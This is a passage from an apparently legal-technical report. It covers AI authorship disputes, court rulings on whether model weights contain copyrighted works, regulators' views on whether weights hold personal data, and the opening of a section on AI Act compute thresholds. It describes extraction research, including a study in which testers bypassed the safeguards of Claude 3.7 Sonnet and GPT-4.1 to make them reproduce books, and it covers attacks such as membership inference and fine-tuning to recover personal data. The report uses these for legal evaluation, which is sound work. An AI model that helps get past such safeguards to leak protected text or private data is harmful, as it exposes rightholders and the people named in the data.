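Allen sued the Office in the federal district court in Colorado on 26 September 2024. He asked for judgment without a trial in August 2025, and the Office filed its own request on 16 January 2026. The law firm McBrayer reported that both sides had finished their written arguments, and it expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of the year. The case was still pending on 28 May, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). By then the Supreme Court had declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, in which an appeals court held that an AI system cannot be an author. *Thaler* left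 open what a human must do to be the author of a work made with AI, and Allen's case raises that question.

Under a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges interpret statutes for themselves, so Judge William J. Martínez can decide afresh what "author" means and whether control is the right proxy for authorship. He owes much more deference to the U.S. Copyright Office's finding about Midjourney. The Office argues in its brief that the finding must stand if substantial evidence in its own file supports it. On that view, the judge cannot consider how Midjourney works now, or prompts that Allen chose not to submit.

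The ruling may settle less than artists hope, whichever side wins. The Office says the case does not concern newer models, released from early 2025, that let users edit an image step by step in plain English. It also argues that if Allen wins, the court should tell it to reconsider his application, not to register the picture.

### Li v. Liu

On 27 November 2023, less than three months after the final refusal in Allen's case, the Beijing Internet Court reached the opposite result in *Li v. Liu*. Li had made an image with Stable Diffusion and sued Liu for infringing the copyright in it. The court agreed with the U.S. position that only a human can be an author. But according to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the judgment, the court held that Li was the author because the choice of more than 150 prompts and the later adjustments reflected Li's "intellectual achievements" and personal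 expression.

Stable Diffusion also starts from random noise, so a difference in technology is unlikely to explain the different results. The Beijing court's proxy was the user's creative choices, while the Office's is the user's control over the output. Allen's 624 prompts and Photoshop work would have made a strong case in Beijing. Japan's official guidelines of May 2024 also favour users like Allen more than the American approach does, since they list the number of attempts and the selection among outputs as relevant factors.

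The Beijing approach is easier to apply, because a court can read a list of prompts without knowing how a diffusion model works. It is also easier to game. Anyone can write a script that submits 150 slightly different prompts, so a court that relies on the number would have to check whether a person had made real choices among them. A low number can also be hard to judge. *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports on a legal fight over Tung Tung Sahur, a popular cartoon character that somebody created with seven prompts. A court that followed *Li v. Liu* would have to decide whether seven prompts can contain enough creative choice. The number would make no difference to the U.S. Copyright Office, and the creator would have a better case with a preliminary sketch or a record of edits to particular parts of the image.

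## Deciding whether a model contains copyrighted works

If an AI model still contains a copyrighted text, song or photograph from its training data after training, the model itself may be an unlawful copy. Its developer may infringe copyright by storing the model or offering it to the public, even if no customer ever asks for the work.

*Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports more than a hundred pending lawsuits alleging that generative AI infringes copyright. Most challenge the copying developers did to train their models, and a growing number challenge what the models produce. Courts paid little attention to the model itself until November 2025, when the London and Munich judgments were issued a week apart. American courts have rejected claims that a model is a derivative work of everything it was trained on, but none has yet decided whether a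 model's weights are a copy of particular works.

### Measuring extraction

An examiner cannot search a file of weights for a poem, because the weights are only numbers. The usual test is to give the model the beginning of a passage and find out how likely it is to continue with the original words. A language model generates one token at a time, so the probability of reproducing the whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

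*P* = *p₁* × *p₂* × … × *pₙ*

Here *pᵢ* is the probability of the correct token at position *i* when all earlier tokens are correct. If a passage has 50 tokens and each has a probability of 0.99, *P* is about 0.6, and the model will reproduce the passage word for word in about three attempts out of five. At 0.9 per token, *P* is about 0.005, or one attempt in 194. An examiner who has the weights can calculate *P* directly, without generating any text. Someone who has only a chat window usually has to repeat the prompt and count how often the model reproduces the passage.

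Sampling settings greatly affect how often a model reproduces a memorised passage. If every step of a 50-token passage is a choice between the correct token at 90% and a single rival at 10%, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 makes the passage appear in more than half of attempts instead of once in 194. A temperature of zero, which always selects the most probable token, can hide a memorised passage. If 49 of the 50 tokens have a probability of 99% but one has 45% and a rival has 50%, the model will get that token wrong every time. At a temperature of 1, the same model would produce the exact passage in about 27% of attempts.

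A model can give a high probability to a text it has not memorised, because some texts are easy to predict. If a model that had never seen a passage could guess each token with a probability of 0.3 (an invented figure), it would get 50 tokens in a row right about once in 10²⁶ attempts. A success rate of one in 194 is therefore overwhelming evidence that the model learned the passage in training. But the same model would guess a five-token phrase about once in 400 attempts, so a short match is weak evidence. A good control is to run the same test on similar texts that the developer cannot have used, such as those written after training ended.

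*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 3,000 experiments on 200 books and 14 models whose weights are public. By its measure, most of the models had not memorised most of the books, even in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some books entirely, including *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given the first few words of that book and run without random sampling, the model produced almost the whole book nearly verbatim.

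Removing the randomness matters for a text of that length. If a book had 100,000 tokens and each had a probability of 0.99, random sampling would almost never produce a perfect copy, because it would pick the wrong token about a thousand times. Examiners who rely on sampling therefore learn more from testing short passages spread across a book than from trying to reproduce the whole text.

Commercial models are harder to test because their developers keep the weights private and add filters. Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them. They first gave each model a short phrase from the opening of a book and asked it to continue. If the answer scored at least 0.6 for similarity to the real text, they repeatedly asked the model for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request directly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1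 did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. Extraction did not always succeed. The researchers chose the settings that yielded the most text from each model, so their results show what a determined tester can get rather than what an ordinary customer would see.

The refusals matter to a decision-maker as much as the successes, because they show that a model's failure to reproduce a work in a chat window proves little about whether its weights contain that work. Much of this research comes from a small group that includes Cooper, a computer scientist at Yale, and Lemley, a Stanford law professor who has represented Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic in copyright cases, though he had no clients as of July 2026. They disclose this, and their findings are inconvenient for both sides, but confirmation from a separate team would be valuable.

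### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty had greatly narrowed its copyright claim against Stability AI by the time Mrs Justice Joanna Smith gave judgment on 4 November 2025. It had accepted that there was no evidence of training in the United Kingdom, as Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* explains. It dropped its claims about training and about the model's output, and its database rights claim ended as a result.

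That left *secondary* infringement, which covers people who import or deal in an article that they know, or have reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". According to Adde (2026), Getty argued in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that Stable Diffusion was such an article because making its weights would have infringed Getty's copyright if Stability had done it in Britain. On this reading, the model could be an infringing copy without containing any photographs, because Stability had copied photographs to make it.

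The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a file of weights, can be an "article". But the claim failed because she held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy of the work at some point, and both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion's weights never had.

Getty's reading has some support in the idea that a company should not escape copyright by training a model abroad and shipping it to Britain, but it has no obvious limit. Under it, if a consultant photocopied a book without permission in order to write a report, the report would be an infringing copy even if it did not reproduce a line of the book. Mrs Justice Smith nevertheless gave Getty permission to appeal in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), a short High Court ruling on 16 December, where she called the point a question of law on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ".

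It would be a mistake to cite the same ruling as a decision on training. Mrs Justice Smith dismissed the abandoned claims, but she had the order record that Getty had pursued them until closing submissions before dropping them. She wanted to prevent any later suggestion, in Britain or elsewhere, that the court had decided them. She also did not decide whether a photograph that a model had memorised would count as a copy, because nobody presented her with an example.

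### GEMA v OpenAI

The Munich judges had such evidence a week later in the chatbot's answers to GEMA's simple requests for the lyrics of nine songs. The court considered the texts too long and complex to be a coincidence and concluded that the models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, must contain them.

EU law gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part". The court ruled that this includes lyrics stored as probability values in a model's parameters, even though nobody can read them without running the model. It also held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics in the chatbot's answers, which it treated as a further reproduction and a communication to the public.

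OpenAI relied on the exception for text and data mining, which allows people to copy works they can lawfully access to analyse them by computer. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* describes how the court followed a 2024 Hamburg decision about the image collection LAION in dividing the process into three phases: assembling the training data, training the model on it, and using the model. The court considered that the exception did not cover lyrics that remained in the finished model, because keeping them there served no further analysis.

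### GEMA v Suno

On 31 July 2026, the same chamber applied this reasoning to music. Suno, an American company, offers a generator that turns text prompts into songs. GEMA sued over six compositions, including "Daddy Cool" and the German hit "Atemlos durch die Nacht", this time claiming the music but not the lyrics. Conventus Law gives a detailed account of the judgment.

Suno had trained on millions of recordings, including the six, which it took from YouTube by circumventing a download restriction. Its software converted the audio into tokens by rounding the values to a limited set of levels, which discards fine detail. The finished model therefore did not contain the original recordings, as both sides knew, and the dispute was about the compositions.

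GEMA's evidence came from 338 prompts. Each contained a song's lyrics, its title and a style tag, but nothing about the melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. GEMA ran identical prompts between 4 and 176 times. The judges compared the results with the originals note by note and found, for example, that the output for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" repeated both the melody and the way the composition builds.

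The court then considered whether the melodies came from chance, the prompts or the model. It ruled out chance because the resemblance was too close. It ruled out the prompts because the same lyrics fit many different tunes, even though they affect which syllables fall on stressed beats. It therefore concluded that the melodies came from the model. Suno objected that GEMA had provoked the results by trying so often. The court answered that one matching output per song was enough, and that repeating an identical prompt does not steer a model towards a particular result, because the input, the parameters and the probabilities stay the same.

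This is right about steering, but repeated attempts do make a chance match more likely. As a rough illustration, suppose a tune could continue with any of five notes at each step. A particular five-note phrase would turn up by accident about once in 3,125 attempts, so 176 attempts would have about a 5% chance of producing it. A particular 30-note phrase would turn up about once in 10²¹ attempts, so making 176 attempts would make no practical difference. The court's conclusion is therefore safe for long matches but wouldn't be for a short hook. Real pop melodies are more predictable than this, so a musicologist could have helped by assessing how unusual the matching passages were.

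The court refused Suno's request for an expert opinion on both memorisation and similarity. On memorisation, it reasoned that Suno had not engaged with the studies in evidence or offered another explanation for the resemblance. On similarity, it held that the test is what an average listener would recognise, which the judges could decide for themselves. The first reason is procedurally sound, since a party that holds the model but explains nothing has little ground for complaint. It would carry less weight against a developer that presented its own tests.

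Suno also argued that its model's parameters could not hold even 1% of the training data. The court found this irrelevant because GEMA had never claimed that the model stored everything. Research links memorisation to how often a work appears in the training data, and Suno itself had described this effect for popular songs. The judges also dropped a detail of their earlier ruling in the OpenAI case, which had described the lyrics as taken over "completely". They now held that a model memorises a work if its parameters retain at least part of the content itself, beyond general patterns, even if the copy is not exact.

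The court explained how numbers spread across a model can be a copy by comparing them with JPEG and MP3 files. A progressively stored JPEG scatters the information about any part of a picture through the file. An MP3 leaves out sounds that people would not notice, yet nobody doubts that it is a copy of the song. Suno replied that a reproduction needs a stable storage state that someone can locate and read out repeatedly. The court found that this condition was met for anyone with full access to the parameters, and added that the law does not require repeatable playback anyway.

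The comparisons show that a copy can be scattered and incomplete, but they are less helpful for deciding whether a particular model contains one. A JPEG holds one picture and always displays it, while a model's weights are shared across millions of works and may reproduce a given tune once in 176 attempts.

GEMA did lose one of its claims because of that number. Making a work available to the public means letting people access it when they choose, and the court held that users who may have to try 176 times don't have that kind of access. GEMA won on a broader right of communication to the public. On this view, Suno infringed as soon as it offered a model that held the songs ready for retrieval, whether or not anyone retrieved them.

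The most far-reaching passage concerns the exception for text and data mining. The court held that the exception does not cover memorised works, and that Suno had lost the exception's protection by circumventing YouTube's restriction. It added that if current technology cannot prevent memorisation, training on protected works falls outside the exception. Developers of large models would find it very hard to prevent memorisation. The court applied American law to Suno's training in the United States and rejected the fair use defence, but did not decide whether the weights are a reproduction under that law.

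### Like Company v Google

The Court of Justice of the EU now has its first case about generative AI. The Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google over its chatbot Gemini, and a court in Budapest referred four questions to the Court, two of them about training. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, published his opinion on 3 November 2026.

The facts of the Like Company case are poorly suited to deciding whether a model contains a work. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Like Company does not claim copyright in its articles, but relies on a separate right that protects press publishers against the online use of their publications. Its one example is an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. When a user asked Gemini for a summary, the answer described a pool 25 metres long and 15 metres wide that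 the article had never mentioned. That answer is bad evidence of memorisation, both because Gemini invented the pool and because it could fetch pages from the web.

*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advised the court to reject the training questions as hypothetical because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. It added that training is in any case not an "online use" of a press publication. Szpunar answered the questions anyway for completeness, but warned that on hypothetical matters he would "sometimes express a provisional view only", which he might refine in later cases.

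Szpunar discusses the weights under the heading "The trained model in itself", in a part of the opinion whose title states that using works for training involves acts of reproduction. That part also covers the stages before training and the training run, when developers plainly do make copies, so its title does not amount to a finding that weights are copies. The whole discussion is advice on a question that he thinks the court should not answer.

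The Advocate General was more definite about the mining exception. He considers that it generally permits training on protected works, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes two limits. Developers must have lawful access, so they cannot use pirate sites or circumvent technical protection, and they must respect machine-readable objections from rightholders. Suno would have breached the first limit. But a general permission to train is hard to reconcile with the Munich court's view that the exception does not apply if developers cannot prevent memorisation.

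Szpunar focused mostly on retrieval, where Gemini fetches an article and uses it in an answer. He would find a relevant reproduction if the chatbot got around a paywall or a block on scraping, or if the answer reused the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needed the original. Like Company's example does not appear to meet this test. Neither condition depends on what Gemini's weights contain, so a claimant complaining about retrieved text does not need to address memorisation.

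### Why London and Munich disagreed

The difference in evidence explains most of the split between the two rulings. If the Munich judges had heard evidence that the model never stored any of the works at issue, GEMA would have lost under their own test, which requires the content to be in the parameters. If Mrs Justice Smith had seen Stable Diffusion produce near-exact copies of Getty's photographs from simple prompts, Stability could hardly have kept the agreement that its model held no copies, and she would have had to decide a question she never reached.

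The statutes explain some of the rest, more because the claimants had to take different legal routes than because the definitions of copying differ. British law also defines copying broadly, including storage of a work in any medium by electronic means. But Getty could not prove that training took place in Britain, so it had to rely on the rules about imported articles. GEMA could sue directly over reproduction in Germany, because OpenAI's models were available there and Suno's was on German servers. The mining exception also took up much of both Munich judgments but played no part in the London decision on secondary infringement.

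Differences between the models are the weakest explanation for the different outcomes. Image generators and language models both store what they learn as weights. The lyrics of nine songs take up about 20 kilobytes as plain text, so a 3.44-gigabyte file like Stable Diffusion's could hold them more than 100,000 times over. The kind of work does affect how easily copying can be proved. Anyone can compare lyrics word by word, but two photographs may look similar only because they show the same landmark.

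### Does a model store what it can regenerate?

The main criticism of the Munich rulings is that a model can regenerate a text without storing it. MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* describes two views of memorisation. Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann treat it as a property of the model, present whenever someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a training work by querying the model. Larroyed disputes that memorisation should be a legal concept. Okoń, in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, also questions whether a "probabilistic, non-perceptible encoding" should count as reproduction.

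Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* makes the technical version of the objection by tracing where the copies are stored. Developers keep ordinary copies on disk while they collect and clean the data. During training, the copies in memory are mostly temporary because the software keeps overwriting them. After training, there are only weights. This correctly describes where the files are, but it does not settle whether the model contains the works, because each batch of data changes the weights before the software discards the batch, and memorisation consists of those changes.

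A system can regenerate text without storing it. A short program can print a million digits of pi without containing them, because the digits follow from a rule. Similarly, a model can complete a common phrase from a poem it has never seen. But song lyrics and novels do not follow from a rule. If a title and a simple request bring back a long original text, the information must have come from the model, because the prompt was too short to supply it. The Munich court ruled out chance and prompting as explanations, which answers the criticism well for long passages but poorly for short or predictable ones.

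Critics who accept this can still object that information about a work is not a copy of it. This form of the objection is stronger, and no experiment can answer it. With random sampling, a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost every possible text. If the law treated every text a model could produce as a copy, every model would count as a copy of almost every text. Courts therefore need to decide how probable a text must be before the model counts as containing a copy, and that is a legal decision.

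Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to choose a functional one, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if it is straightforward to extract. They consider this unsatisfying as policy but likely under current law. The Munich court's threshold is lower. One match in 176 attempts is about the same rate as for the 50-token passage at 0.9 per token, and few people would call that straightforward. Applied to the evidence above, the two tests would probably lead to these results:

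| Evidence | Munich court | Functional test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B gives back nearly all of a Harry Potter book from its first few words | Copy | Copy |
| Suno's generator reproduces a melody, in one case after up to 176 identical prompts | Copy | Doubtful |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4.1 continues a book only after a tester bypasses its safeguards | Probably a copy, if the tester did not supply the text | Depends on whether the safeguards count |
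| Nobody shows that Stable Diffusion memorised a photograph | No copy | No copy |

If the functional test takes safeguards into account in the third case, a developer could turn a copy into a non-copy by adding a filter, and a thief could turn it back by removing the filter, although the weights had not changed. It would make more sense to judge the weights without the filter, and to consider the filter when assessing the harm and who is responsible for the output. The Munich court's reasoning partly allows for this. Conventus Law points out that the court held Suno directly liable because the works were both memorised and reproduced in response to open-ended prompts. A developer whose model reproduced a work only when users pushed it towards that work would need a separate assessment.

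Anyone who has to decide such a case before the law settles should record facts useful under either threshold: the exact passages, the prompts, the number of attempts, the settings, whether search and filters were on, and, if the weights are available, the probability the model assigns to each passage.

### Where the appeals stand

None of the four cases is over. Getty has permission to appeal on all its secondary infringement grounds. Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending, and Pinsent Masons reported in 2026 that the Court of Appeal was about to hear it. If Getty wins, a model could be an infringing copy in Britain without containing any copyrighted works, and evidence of memorisation would matter much less. If Getty loses, the next claimant will need that evidence. Mrs Justice Smith refused Stability permission to appeal against the trade mark findings, so the company would have to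 ask the Court of Appeal directly, as IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* notes.

OpenAI's appeal is before the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The judgment against Suno was not final when it came out, and Suno could appeal to the same court. Conventus Law thought an appeal likely and expected the standard for memorisation and the 176 prompts to be among its main targets. The LAION case, which concerns the text and data mining exception, is before Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

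The judges in Luxembourg have begun deliberating on Like Company's case but have set no date for judgment. The Advocate General's advice does not bind them, though they often follow it. If they agree that the training questions are hypothetical, they might not rule on weights at all. In that case, an EU-wide answer might have to wait for an appeal court, perhaps the one hearing OpenAI's case, to refer the question, since the Munich chamber saw no need to do so in the Suno case.

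## Deciding whether a model contains personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and storing such information counts as processing it. If a model's weights hold personal data, whoever stores the weights needs a legal basis, and people can ask to see the data about them or have it corrected or erased. Unlawful training may then also make it unlawful to use the finished model. If the weights hold no personal data, the law still covers the training data and the model's input and output text, but not the model itself.

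In April 2024 the privacy group noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT had given false information about a person. According to *Generative AI and data protection*, OpenAI neither corrected the information nor answered a request to know what data it was processing. A filter could stop the chatbot from repeating the error, but whether OpenAI would also have to change the model depends on what the weights contain.

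### The Hamburg paper

The Hamburg data protection authority's discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024) concludes that language models store no personal data. Software splits the name "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller" and represents each as a number. In training, the model learns, for instance, that "Mü" is followed more often by "ller" than by "he", which would form "Mühe", the German word for effort. The authority considers this a fact about language rather than about Mia Müller.

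The paper then compares tokens with items that the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Each of these points to a particular person or something that belongs to them, but a fragment like "ller" does not.

Hamburg accepts that researchers have extracted personal details from models, but doubts that this changes the legal answer. Under CJEU case law, a way of identifying someone counts only if it is lawful and takes no disproportionate effort. Extraction takes expertise, usually requires the original training data to check the results, and may break German criminal law if the attacker gets around technical protections. Hamburg mentions a study in which 25 million queries cost only $200, but objects that this figure leaves out the researchers' time and the work of comparing the output with nine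 terabytes of text.

On this view, a company can keep a language model on its server without any duties under the GDPR, and it is not responsible for the developer's unlawful training. People can still demand access, correction or erasure for what users type into the system and what it produces. Denmark's authority reached a similar conclusion in 2023 by comparing a model to a statistical report.

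Hamburg's position is most persuasive on practical grounds. Nobody can look up one person in a file of weights, so it may be impossible for any company to honour a right to erase that person's entry. People mostly suffer harm when a system reveals or invents something about them, which Hamburg's approach does regulate.

The argument from tokens is much weaker, because it would also apply to an ordinary document. A text file containing Mia Müller's name is also a series of numbers, and no single number contains information about her. Whether a file or model contains personal data depends on whether someone can recover information about a person from the arrangement of its numbers. Whole books have been extracted from models, which shows that weights can retain particular sequences. Checking extracted text doesn't always require the training data, since people can recognise their own phone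 numbers.

Hamburg is right, however, that a correct answer may be a lucky guess. This is a bigger problem than in copyright cases because personal facts are short. Chance alone explains a model giving the right day and month of birth for three of 1,000 private individuals, but not for 40. As with copyrighted texts, the control is to ask about people who do not appear in the training data.

### The European Data Protection Board's test

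Other authorities disagreed with Hamburg. Baden-Württemberg's authority, for example, noted that numbers can encode data that can be used to identify a person, as A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI* reports. In September 2024, the Irish authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, to settle the matter. In December, the EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that authorities must decide case by case.

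Some models fail immediately because their purpose is to provide personal data from their training, such as a model fine-tuned to imitate one person's voice. Any other model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if both of these likelihoods are insignificant for every person whose data the developer used:

1. The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about that person directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods.
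2. The likelihood that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, intentionally or not.

The assessment must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the company or anyone else. Relevant factors include the training data and method, who can access the model, what other information an attacker might have, the cost and time involved, and the available technology. The company must also consider people who were not meant to have access to the model. Inaccurate information can count as personal data, so errors in a model's output are not enough to show that it contains none.

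The EDPB gives authorities a list of evidence to examine, which is neither exhaustive nor conclusive:

- *Data selection.* Which sources did the developer choose or exclude, and how did it filter out, reduce or disguise personal data before training?
- *Training design.* Did the developer use methods that discourage memorisation, and in particular privacy-preserving techniques such as differential privacy? Did it add protections to the output?
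- *Analysis.* Do audits and code reviews show that the engineers built what they had planned?
- *Attack testing.* How often and how well did the company test the model against known attacks? These include regurgitation of training data, membership inference (working out whether a person's data was in the training set) and model inversion (reconstructing training data from the model's behaviour).
- *Documentation.* This covers impact assessments, advice from the company's data protection officer, the ratio of training data to parameters, test reports, and what the company told its customers about remaining risks.

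Membership inference can harm someone even if the model never reproduces any information about them. If a hospital trained a model only on HIV patients, learning that someone's record was in the training set would reveal their diagnosis.

Differential privacy is potentially the best evidence on the list because it comes with a mathematical guarantee. In its basic form, training meets the standard if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible trained models,

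Pr[training on *D* gives a model in *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[training on *D′* gives a model in *S*]

In differential privacy, a smaller ε means that less can be learned from the model about whether a record was in the training data. At ε = 0.1, including the record makes any outcome at most about 11% more likely. At ε = 10, it can make an outcome up to about 22,000 times more likely, which is hardly any protection. The protection also depends on what counts as a record. If each record is one web page and a person appears on 50 pages, an ε of 0.1 per page becomes 5 for the person, whose data can then make an outcome up to about 148 times more likely. An authority should therefore ask for the value of ε and the unit it protects, and not accept the use of differential privacy alone as proof.

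If the documentation does not show that the company took effective measures to make the model anonymous, the authority can find that the company breached the GDPR's accountability principle. The company therefore bears the burden of proof in practice.

The Board's approach is sound in principle because it depends on what someone can recover from the model, and how a computer stores a fact makes no difference to the person it concerns. But the approach is expensive to apply and gives no figure for "insignificant". An unchanged model can also lose its anonymous status if researchers discover a better attack. The Board's position on the technical question is still stronger than Hamburg's. Hamburg's worry about impossible erasure requests is a reason to choose remedies carefully, but it has no bearing on what the weights contain.

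### One model, two ways of releasing it

Suppose a company trains a language model on web pages that mention 10 million people and claims that the model is anonymous. This claim does not fail immediately, because the model is meant to summarise documents.

The company first tests queries by prompting the model about 3,000 people picked at random, and it obtains no personal data. By the rule of three, this suggests that its prompts would work for fewer than 0.1% of the 10 million people, which could still be almost 10,000. Since the Board's test protects every one of them, the company also has to look for those at greatest risk, such as people with unusual names whose details appear on many copied pages.

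A retired shopkeeper's address and old criminal conviction appear on 60 pages. No prompt produces them through the public interface, but a specialist with the weights can recover both with several days' work by fine-tuning the model on similar news stories.

If the company offers the model only through an interface, its customers cannot carry out this attack. Suppose 50 employees can access the weights, contracts forbid extraction, logs would reveal it, and each employee has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying it and succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.5%. An authority might accept this as insignificant if the company also shows that the weights are well protected against theft. Or it might refuse, because 0.5% is a high risk of exposing a criminal record and the company's own specialist has shown that the attack works. The EDPB expects authorities to consider direct access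 to the model even when filters protect its output.

Now suppose the company publishes the weights and 100,000 people download them. If each person has the same chance as before of recovering the shopkeeper's details, the chance that at least one succeeds is more than 99.99%. The figures are invented and the downloaders would not act independently, but more downloaders still make recovery more likely. Filters no longer help, and the company cannot recall the model when someone finds an easier attack. The claim that the model is anonymous should fail here, even though the weights are identical in both cases. If the company had removed the 60 pages before training, it would have had a much stronger claim for either release.

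### EDPS v SRB and the digital omnibus

The CJEU has not decided whether weights can be personal data, but its most important recent ruling on the definition of personal data came on 4 September 2025. The court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), explains that the case arose from the 2017 rescue of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had to decide whether former shareholders and creditors deserved compensation. It sent some of their comments to an outside firm in pseudonymised form, with codes replacing the names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, objected that the SRB had not told the shareholders and creditors about this.

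Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) summarises three holdings: personal opinions necessarily relate to the people who hold them, pseudonymised data is not always personal data for the recipient, and the duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that this regulation defines personal data exactly as the GDPR does.

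The second holding confirms the relative approach, under which the same information can be personal data for one organisation and not for another. A developer with the weights, the training data and a team of specialists might therefore hold personal data in a model while a customer with only a chat window does not. Similarly, VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data* (2024) had already proposed that lawyers judge a model from the perspective of the people who write the prompts and see the output.

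The ruling helps AI companies less than it might seem to. The firm that received the SRB's comments lacked the key that linked codes to names. Someone who extracts a sentence about Mia Müller from a model needs no such key, because the sentence includes her name. The obstacle is how hard the sentence is to extract, which the Board's test already takes into account.

The European Commission's "digital omnibus", a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, would add a version of the relative approach to the GDPR. Under the proposed wording, information would not be personal data for an organisation that has no means reasonably likely to identify the person, even if a later recipient does. This could matter a great deal for open weights, because the Board's test includes what downloaders can do. It would not help a developer that can itself extract the data. Until an amendment takes effect,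 authorities have to apply the existing definition.

### The Italian ChatGPT decision

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, came closest to ruling on whether a major model contains personal data. After a fault in March 2023 showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations, the Garante temporarily barred OpenAI from processing data about people in Italy. It lifted the ban in April on several conditions, including that OpenAI let people correct false information about themselves or, if correction was technically impossible, have their data erased.

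At a hearing in April 2024, OpenAI made much the same argument that Hamburg published three months later. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) records the company's position that its model is not a database and that data becomes "dematerialised" once software has converted it into tokens. When OpenAI accepts an erasure request, it stops ChatGPT from returning the information and filters it out of the training data for future models, but neither step removes anything from the existing weights.

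Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign. It found, among other things, that the company had not identified a legal basis for training before it launched ChatGPT, had not told people that it was using their data, and had not checked users' ages. None of these infringements depended on whether the weights held personal data. The Garante sent its Irish counterpart the questions of inaccurate output and of whether "legitimate interests" could justify the training, because it considered those matters ongoing when OpenAI set up in Ireland.

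The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. It held that the Irish authority had become responsible for OpenAI on 15 February 2024, and that the Garante should have handed over every pending case, including those about completed infringements. It did not decide OpenAI's nine other grounds. *Establish, Then Escape?* finds the reasoning on jurisdiction unpersuasive and warns that it leaves a gap in enforcement for the period when a company launches a product. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that the court had already suspended the decision in 2025. Neither the fine nor its annulment is authority on whether a model contains personal data.

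### When the data cannot be removed

An authority that finds personal data in a model has to choose a remedy, but its options are limited because the weights that help to reproduce one person's address also contribute to many other answers. Engineers can't delete those weights without affecting the other answers.

Filtering the model's output is quick and cheap, but it leaves the weights unchanged. Further fine-tuning can teach the model to give a corrected answer or refuse, but the old information may still be recoverable, so the authority should ask for a repeat of the attack that first revealed it. Retraining from scratch without the data is the most reliable method, but it is by far the most expensive and works only if the developer can find every copy in the training set.

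The EDPB says authorities may impose a fine, temporarily restrict processing, or order a company to erase the part of the dataset that it processed unlawfully. If that is not possible, they may order it to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. Any such order must be proportionate, which depends on the risk to people, the gravity of the breach, the amount of data, and what is technically and financially feasible. An authority may also consider whether the company could remedy the breach by retraining the model. It can order erasure even if no one has complained.

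Destroying a model over one false statement would be hard to justify if the model was trained mostly on lawful data. A better order would require the developer to add a filter immediately, test the weights, and remove the data before the next training run. Deleting the model is easier to defend if the developer built it largely from unlawfully obtained data, such as stolen medical records, because removing that data would leave little to keep.

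The finding also affects other companies that use the model. If the model contains personal data, the EDPB expects a company that deploys it to have checked whether the developer trained it lawfully, including whether a court or authority had already found a breach. If the model is anonymous, the EDPB and Hamburg agree that unlawful training by the developer does not affect the lawfulness of its later use. National law can add restrictions. Italy, for example, bars anyone from using data processed in breach of data protection rules.

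Open weights make any order harder to enforce. An authority can tell the developer to stop distributing the model and delete its copy, but may have no way of finding the people who have already downloaded it.

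## Deciding whether a model crosses a training-compute threshold

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on the providers of systemic-risk models. These providers must test their models adversarially, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Whether a model belongs in this tier usually depends on how many arithmetic operations its training took. Before anyone can count these operations, someone has to decide which ones to include.

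### The lower line at 10²³ FLOP

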